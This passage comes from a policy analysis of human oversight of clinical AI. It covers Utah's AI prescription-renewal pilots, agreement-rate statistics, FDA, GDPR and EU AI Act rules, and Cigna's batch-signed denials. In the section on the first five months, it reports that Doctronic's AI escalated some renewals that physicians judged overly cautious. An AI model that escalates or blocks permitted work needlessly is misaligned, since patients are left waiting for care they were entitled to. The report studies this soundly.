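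### Withdrawing an approval

A reviewer may also change their mind after later steps have gone ahead. In a different version of the discharge case, the laboratory files the poor kidney result at 10:15 instead of 9:10. By then, the doctor has approved the dose (9:30), the blood test (9:35) and the message (9:40). At 10:20, the doctor sees the result and withdraws approval for the 80 mg dose.

| Item | What has taken effect by 10:20 | Status of the approval | What has to happen |
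|---|---|---|---|
| Today's dose | A nurse gave 80 mg at 10:00 | Withdrawn, too late for this dose | The doctor examines the patient and decides how to monitor him |
| Prescription to take home | The pharmacy has received it but not dispensed it | Withdrawn | The software sends a cancellation, and someone confirms that the pharmacy has acted on it |
| Blood test in a week | The laboratory has booked it | Reopened | The booking stays until the doctor chooses an earlier date |
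| Message to the patient | He has read it | Reopened | A nurse tells him in person, and a corrected message goes for approval |

The withdrawal also means that the doctor has to reconsider the plan's assumption that the patient would leave at noon, a decision none of the agents made.

The software should first pause any steps that haven't happened yet, such as dispensing the prescription. It can do this automatically if it notifies the ward, because a short pause is usually easier to correct than another action. Staff then need to check what has already happened, since the software's list may be out of date. If the pharmacist handed over the tablets but hadn't recorded it, a cancellation message alone would leave the patient with them. A clinician must separately approve any compensating action, such as giving extra fluids.

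Version numbers on the later proposals show which decisions to reopen, but a clinician has to settle each one, because the patient still needs a blood test. In *The 21st Century Cures Act, Expressed in Go*, Dhanave describes Bodh's cascade but no way to withdraw an approval, so anyone adapting that design would have to add both the version numbers and a withdrawal procedure.

The software should also notify the people who approved the later steps. The colleague who approved the message at 9:40 checked it against a dose that was valid at the time, and may be the one the patient calls with questions.

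The audit trail should record the withdrawal as a new entry with its own time and reason, and keep the 9:30 approval. If the software replaced "approved" with "withdrawn", the nurse would appear to have given 80 mg at 10:00 without authorisation.

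## Utah's prescribing pilots, where physician approval is withdrawn in stages

Utah is testing services in which a company removes the physician's approval in stages as its AI system builds a track record. Hospitals, by contrast, add reviewers when one reviewer misses too many errors. The Utah services are already used with real patients, unlike Bodh and ClinGuard.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for a single company. State and federal laws do not otherwise allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and Nolla Health writes new ones for acne creams and gels. Two other companies have permission to handle prescriptions.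 August AI can refill long-term medicines, and Legion can renew psychiatric medicines.

### From a photographed pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's procedure for renewing prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft". A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts' pharmacy data for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

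The software must escalate a case to a physician if the pharmacy data show a different dose, the patient's information conflicts, or the case is complex or suggests a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician. However, a patient whose label the software can't read gets only a technical-support address.

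### The stages

In each pilot, physicians at first approve prescriptions before they go out. They later review every case afterward, and then only a sample. The Nolla figures come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and the Legion figures come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

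| | Doctronic | Nolla | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | Next 1,000 requests |
| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals a month | At least 10% a month | A random sample each month |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | No figure reported | Over 98%, then over 99% |
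| Reporting of harm | When the company learns of it, with no deadline | Within 24 hours | In monthly reports |

Doctronic's monthly reports must give the numbers of accepted and denied requests, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. They must also include complaints and a random selection of anonymised cases. The company must send the state a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

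Cybernews reports that two Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription in Nolla's first stage, which makes it stricter than Doctronic's in that respect. The second review will add little unless the two physicians judge independently. Accounts of the next stage vary slightly, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts it at about 500 patients, which may be the total for both stages.

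August AI's refills also start with approval before release and later move to review after release, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay reports that the company needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into its pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so continuing beyond October 2026 required the single extension the agreement allows. Nolla started its first stage on October 5, 2026, and a month later HealthDay still described the later stages as plans.

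In phase one, a reviewer's rejection is lossless in the first sense, because nothing has gone to the pharmacy. In phase two, the patient may already be taking the drug when the reviewer rejects the prescription, so someone has to cancel it and contact the patient. Doctronic's safety protocol has no procedure for this. In phase three, a monthly review of a 30-day renewal could come after the patient has finished the tablets.

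### What the number 250 counts

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and a spokesperson for the state's commerce department told MedPage Today (2026) the same. But the signed safety protocol, Schedule B, sets phase one at "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and does not mention classes, so its number is a total. The office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the state may since have adopted the stricter per-class count.

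The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting 250 per class would require physicians to review at least 2,250 prescriptions. If the requirement is 250 patients in total, spread over about 190 drugs, the software could begin renewing some drugs alone after a physician had reviewed only one renewal of that drug, or none.

The sources also differ on phase two. Schedule B requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases.

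### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the escalations warranted. In 100 requests, that comes to roughly:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
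| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Considered it overly cautious | 9 |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If there were 200 requests, the 91% would be based on 144 recommendations, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 85% to 95%.

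A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought so raised the figure from 91% to 97%. The figure could not have fallen, because no one rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved. If a second physician had questioned 9% of those as well, about six more requests in every 100 would have been in dispute.

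Six questionable renewals in 100 is not necessarily a bad result, because some of the disagreement probably reflects ordinary differences between physicians. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The slides list an independent evaluation as "initiated" but give no findings, so the published figures still depend on the company's reviewers.

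The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of the work to measure them for later phases.

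Doctronic is likely to change its software in response to the nine overly cautious escalations. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more such cases. State officials see less urgency, and in the data sheet quoted by TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

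Tuning also makes the earlier results less relevant. If Doctronic changed the software after 200 patients, only the last 50 patients in phase one would test the new version, and Schedule B does not require the count to restart. ClinGuard's design, by contrast, ties each level of autonomy to one version of a procedure.

### Agreement is not correctness

An agreement rate measures how often a physician and the software give the same answer. They can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they lack the same information.

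Suppose the heart-failure patient goes home on 40 mg of furosemide and asks Doctronic for a renewal three months later. Furosemide is on the approved list. The pharmacy data would show that he had collected his tablets, but not that his kidney function had fallen since. He might truthfully say that he had had his blood test, but not know the result. The software could recommend renewal, and a physician relying on the same information could agree, so the case would count as a success in the monthly report. Requiring physician approval permanently would not fix this unless the reviewer could see the laboratory result or refused to approve without it.

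The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6 addresses this problem. The office accepted that a full medical record helps most in long-term treatment, but decided against making access to it compulsory because many patients have no regular doctor, and pharmacists and telehealth services already refill drugs without a full record. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record a reason if they decline.

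One of the office's arguments was that a physician already reviews every renewal in phase one, but this applies only until phase one ends. The office also argued that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and up-to-date laboratory values for some blood thinners. It proposes no such check for furosemide.

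Careless reviewing can also raise agreement rates. If 12 of 250 recommended renewals are unsafe, a physician who catches four of them, about the one-third rate in the planted-error study of AI-drafted messages, agrees with 98.4% of the recommendations. A physician who catches all 12 agrees with only 95.2%. The software would therefore meet Legion's requirement of more than 98% only under the careless reviewer. A company that employs its own reviewers has a commercial interest in the higher figure, even if every reviewer is honest.

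Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, which did not measure agreement on renewals. Its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in 81%.

Pass marks are still useful because they prevent a company and a regulator from deciding afterwards what counts as good enough. If the two programmes measure agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail by Legion's standard. But applying a pass mark to a small sample often gives the wrong result. If the state required 95% agreement over 100 cases, the size of Nolla's first stage, a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. Nolla's internal tests found agreement above 96%, according to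 NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

A single percentage also counts a needless request for more information the same as a dangerous renewal. Doctronic's risk ratings are therefore more informative than the 91%, though they cover only cases in which someone disagreed. In a better test, outside clinicians with the full medical record would decide a random sample of requests, including requests that Doctronic's physicians had approved, before seeing the AI's answer.

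### What a small sample without harm can show

If the true rate of serious events is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no serious events 5% of the time is about 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious event | True rate could still be up to about |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
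| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1.2% rate would mean 120 serious events in 10,000 renewals. The true rate is probably much lower, since most renewals of common drugs are uneventful, but 250 cases without a serious event are too few to establish that. In the first row, 250 patients are divided evenly among nine drug classes. Each class has about 28 patients, too few to rule out a serious problem with, for example, blood thinners. Counting 250 patients per class would lower each class's limit to 1.2%.

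Even these limits depend on someone noticing every event. Doctronic must report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner will probably go to an emergency department, which may never contact Doctronic. Nolla is better able to notice problems because its patients check in weekly.

A clean record from phase one also reflects the work of both the software and the physician. If the physician stopped three dangerous renewals before they harmed anyone, the outcome data would look the same as if the software had recommended none. To estimate what would happen without physician approval, the state has to count the dangerous recommendations, including those the physician stopped.

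Sampling in phase three is suitable for finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the software issued 2,000 renewals in a month and ten were dangerous, a random 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would miss them about 35% of the time. Reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sampling the rest would make more sense.

### The licensing board's objections

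In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board's members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because otherwise the patient may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Officials told the board that its role was advisory and invited it to examine the data and future proposals. They reserved the right to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, although Schedule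 B gives no numbers for those benchmarks.

Physician approval was still in place, which gave the state a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension. This answered the board's main objection less well, because the pilot is meant to remove that approval.

The board and the AI office disagree because they compare the software with different things. The board compared it with a clinician who properly reassesses the patient at each refill. In its May memo, the AI office compared it with ordinary practice, in which a covering clinician may work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office's comparison is more realistic, but the office had no precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. It also conceded that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can talk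 to the patient in person and may notice things that a text conversation would miss.

The board's criticism changed the programme. After comments from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. It also wanted patients taking any of three blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, with any "yes" answer sent to a physician. The state's slides report one drug removed, while HealthDay reports two.

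The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. It proposed deleting the denial and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. These terms matter more as physician approval is withdrawn, because the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal.

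Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This improves on Doctronic's arrangement because the board has no commercial interest in a high agreement rate. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state also plans to use third-party evaluators in its expanded programme.

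### Earned authority or permanent approval

In October 2026 the American Medical Association said that AI systems should earn clinical authority through evidence. A stricter view is that a clinician should approve every prescription, however well the software has performed. The Utah board's letter comes close to this view, since it treats overseeing refills as a task reserved for licensed practitioners.

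In January the association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In the autumn he said that AI practising alone would have to meet very high standards, as humans do, and that he didn't think it could. This fits the association's principle if he means that the evidence isn't there yet. If he means that no evidence could ever be enough, the principle would in effect require physician approval permanently.

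Permanent approval may let a physician catch a rare danger that a pilot was too small to reveal. But it also adds delay and takes up physicians' time, and Utah already has problems with both. KPCW reports that Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of the state's large hospital groups, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. The evidence on physician review also gives little reason to assume that someone approving hundreds of routine renewals would catch most of the unsafe ones.

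Earned authority is the more persuasive principle, provided that greater possible harm requires more evidence. The main risks of Nolla's eight creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling, so a few hundred closely followed patients may be enough to justify less review. A missed warning sign in a patient taking apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, could lead to a fatal bleed, so 250 patients spread across the whole list are far too few to justify less review for that drug.

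A system should be able to lose the authority it has earned. Utah can cancel Doctronic's agreement at any time, but Schedule B has nothing like ClinGuard's circuit breaker, which would restore physician approval automatically. The state could add such a trigger for each drug class. For example, if a sampled review found a dangerous renewal of a blood thinner, a physician would again have to approve every blood-thinner renewal until the company had found and fixed the cause.

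## What the law requires of human review

Unless a waiver applies, a hospital or insurer has to consult several laws, written for different purposes, to find out what its reviewers must do. Utah, for example, had to waive some of its own rules before software could renew prescriptions. A US exemption determines which decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people, and the AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. California and Arizona regulate how insurers refuse to pay for care.

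| Rule | Must a person decide first? | Must the reviewer give a reason? | Must anyone keep a record? | Can a person intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device exemption | No | No, but the software must reveal its basis | No | The professional must be able to use their own judgement |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | No | Not under this article | Yes, at the person's request, under two of the exceptions |
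| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Not expressly, for clinical systems | No | Yes, automatic logs | Yes, including by stopping the system |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, before a refusal based on medical necessity | Yes, under an older part of the same statute | The state can inspect the software | The clinician makes the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, before a refusal based on medical necessity | Not under this law | Not under this law | The medical director makes the decision |

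### The US exemption for decision support

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Exempt software doesn't need clearance from FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration. The exemption, 21 USC 360j(o)(1)(E), has four criteria, and a software function must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
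2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, the intention being that the professional will not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes it. FDA issued the guidance on January 6 and made a minor correction on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the statute's criteria in other ways.

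For criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers explain who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also give the relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Agent A's proposal to double the furosemide dose should therefore give the date of the kidney result it used, so the doctor knows to look for a newer one.

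FDA doesn't consider criterion 4 met when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. FDA also warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the new guidance moved urgency from criterion 3 to criterion 4 and relaxed what developers must explain about their methods.

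FDA also became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

### Does Bodh's gate meet the criteria?

In *The 21st Century Cures Act, Expressed in Go*, Dhanave argues that software that acts on its own diagnosis is a medical device, while software that waits for a clinician's approval might qualify for the exemption. Dhanave reads criterion 4 as requiring that the clinician can see the basis for a recommendation and that the system waits for the clinician's decision. The statute supports the first requirement, but the second appears in neither the statute nor FDA's recommendations. Dhanave's quotation also leaves out the clause about not relying primarily on the software.

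The exemption doesn't require an approval gate. FDA's examples of software that can qualify include reminders about overdue tests and lists of treatment options, neither of which has to block any action.

Requiring human approval is also not enough to keep software from being classed as a device. One of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, and the professional has time to study the evidence. FDA still classes the software as a device because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the details of its development data or the main factors behind each recommendation. Adding an approval step wouldn't provide that information.

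Bodh's gate has the same limitation. The six labels on a review request include urgency and the deadline, but none covers the evidence for the proposal. A reviewer can see the evidence only if the agent included it in the payload and the hospital's screen displays it.

The gate may help more with criterion 3. Software that sends an order to the pharmacy by itself is doing more than making a recommendation to a professional, and a gate keeps the order a recommendation until someone approves it. This is the best legal argument for Dhanave's design. But FDA also excludes software that gives a specific treatment directive or is meant to replace the professional's judgement. A bare instruction to double the furosemide might fail that test, since the doctor had other reasonable options. Agent A would be more likely to pass if it listed several options with the evidence for each.

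The exemption applies to each software function separately, so a gate in one part of Bodh can't exempt the whole system. Several of its functions could have difficulty qualifying:

| Function | Difficulty under FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Emergency alerts for stroke or sepsis, which Dhanave suggests in place of gated treatment | FDA lists software that detects these conditions and raises an alarm as a device |
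| Scoring a heart-failure patient's risk of readmission | FDA lists software that predicts heart-failure hospitalisation from data such as daily heart rate as a device |
| Receiving home-monitor readings | Analysing repeated measurements can fail criterion 1, though isolated readings generally don't count as a pattern |
| Automatically approving refills already on the patient's plan | No professional receives a recommendation to review |
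| Texting patients | The exemption doesn't cover recommendations to patients, though a text might only pass on a clinician's decision |

Some of these functions may fall outside device regulation for other reasons, such as being purely administrative. Dhanave doesn't present his article as legal advice and says any real deployment would need its own regulatory review.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still be sold if FDA clears it as a device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the example of UpDoc, a narrow, clinician-supervised product built on a language model, which FDA cleared in December 2025.

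### FDA's ideas for generative AI

On August 18, FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not implement any policy change, so the January guidance still applies. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper leaves open which functions count as devices, and formal policy could be months or years away.

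An approval gate would matter more under the paper's ideas than it does for the exemption. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a proposed scale that runs from giving information to directing an action, then acting under a professional's supervision, then acting alone. A separate scale rates the consequences of a wrong output. An agent that sent the furosemide order after a doctor's approval would therefore rank as less risky than one that sent it unsupervised. According to Innolitics, FDA is also considering tests of whether an agent stops for a human checkpoint before an irreversible action.

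In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks FDA to consider the presence and qualifications of a human reviewer when it assesses the consequences of an error. But the Chamber doesn't want safeguards alone to determine whether software is a device. On that view, adding a gate to Bodh would lower its risk but wouldn't by itself determine whether Bodh is a device.

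### GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. An automated decision based on health data also requires either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest and, in either case, suitable safeguards.

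Dhanave argues that Bodh satisfies Article 22 "by construction" because a person reviews every consequential recommendation, so no decision is solely automated. The EU Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan, and that person asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

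A later human step therefore doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. The ruling concerned two separate organisations, and it is uncertain how far it extends to a hospital where a doctor reviews the hospital's own software. But European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 guidelines that token human involvement isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

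An approval log can help a hospital show that its reviewers did this. If the log showed that the doctor opened the 9:10 kidney result and rejected 80 mg because of it, the hospital would have good evidence of a human decision. A log of 500 approvals with no sign that anyone opened a patient's record would suggest that the reviewers weren't making the decisions themselves.

Bodh also makes some decisions that no reviewer sees, because it requests a discharge review only for patients whom the software scores as high-risk. If it scored 1,000 patients and sent 200 to a reviewer, the other 800 could miss out on transitional care without anyone having considered their cases. This might count as a "similarly significant" effect, depending on what the patient lost. Article 22 could matter most for these patients, but a gate that holds only positive proposals would not send their cases to a reviewer.

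### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act cover the main parts of human oversight. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the law as of July 27, 2026. Under it, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

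Article 14 doesn't require human approval before every action, since the power to reverse an output suggests that the system may already have acted. But it does require oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A hospital might reasonably let software send appointment reminders while a person monitors it. The hospital would find it harder to justify an agent that sends a new furosemide dose to the pharmacy and relies on a doctor to notice any mistake later.

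Article 14 expressly requires a human decision before action only for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No similar two-person rule applies to a recommended drug dose.

Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this year's amendments kept this duty but replaced the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning. Article 26 overlaps with the four conditions for meaningful oversight from Duke Health and Erasmus MC, but it doesn't set a minimum time for each review.

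The hospital must also keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a medical dispute, since a patient may discover an injury later. Article 12 doesn't require the logs of clinical systems to include the reviewer's reason, so a hospital could comply with it and still be unable to explain why a doctor approved a proposal. The article's requirement to record the names of the people who verified a result applies only to remote biometric systems.

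Under the EU AI Act, a medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment, though some low-risk devices don't. The Act also lists other uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, decisions by public authorities on eligibility for healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A private insurer's software for refusing individual claims doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

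None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's separate list, such as health insurance pricing | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

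These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. The Act generally covers systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a hospital could keep using an older product that has never had to meet Article 14.

Taylor Wessing reports that legislators considered moving medical devices to a different part of the Act but kept them subject to both its high-risk requirements and device law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets the Commission limit duplicate duties where device law gives equivalent protection. Some details of logging or oversight for medical devices could therefore change before 2028.

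### Cigna: a signature without a review

In insurers' reviews of medical necessity, requiring a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the doctor has reviewed the case. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that the US insurer Cigna used to process claims. The software checked whether a test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file, often in a batch with many others.

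According to company records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That amounts to about 100 hours of work. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours.

PxDx was older rule-based software that matched codes. Unlike an AI agent, it did not plan tasks or write recommendations. The case is still relevant to approval gates because a doctor signed every denial, so an audit that checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong.

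Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple tool for paying common, low-cost claims faster and did not use AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients could still receive a bill they had expected their insurance to pay.

Cigna members filed a class action in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed, including a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employer health plans. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether Cigna had acted unlawfully.

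AI could produce the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight gives the example of a large health plan whose system makes thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the hardest cases, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. Knight was writing for CureIS Healthcare, a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and gives no figures for how often this happens.

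### What California and Arizona require

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers insurers that use AI, an algorithm or another software tool to review medical necessity, so a tool like PxDx would fall within it whether or not it counts as AI. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision and must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

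SB 1120 demands more than the European rules do in what the reviewer must consider. Someone who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds, with the file closed, can't have met its requirement to consider the patient's history. The law also lets state regulators inspect the software. An older part of the same statute requires the insurer to give its clinical reasons for a denial and to tell the treating clinician which professional was responsible.

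Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, it requires a medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or prior authorisation based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The director may therefore read the software's recommendation before deciding, but may not simply adopt it.

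Knight adds that an insurer should be able to name the person who decided and produce the information and reasoning behind the decision. That is sensible advice for proving compliance, but HB 2175 sets out how the director must review a denial and does not specify what the record must contain. An insurer could satisfy an auditor more easily if it kept the version of the rules and the patient data that the director saw, and the director's own reason.

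Both states' laws focus on refusals because refusing treatment harms patients who need it. At a hospital's approval gate, approval can be the more dangerous decision because it releases the drug. A hospital that copied these laws would therefore apply its strictest review to the wrong decisions. As state insurance laws, they also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

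The American Medical Association wants stronger protection and opposes replacing physician review of coverage decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Its chief executive, John Whyte, also wants insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision. Cigna could have answered yes for every PxDx denial that a doctor signed. Patients would learn much more if insurers disclosed whether the physician opened their file, and for how long.
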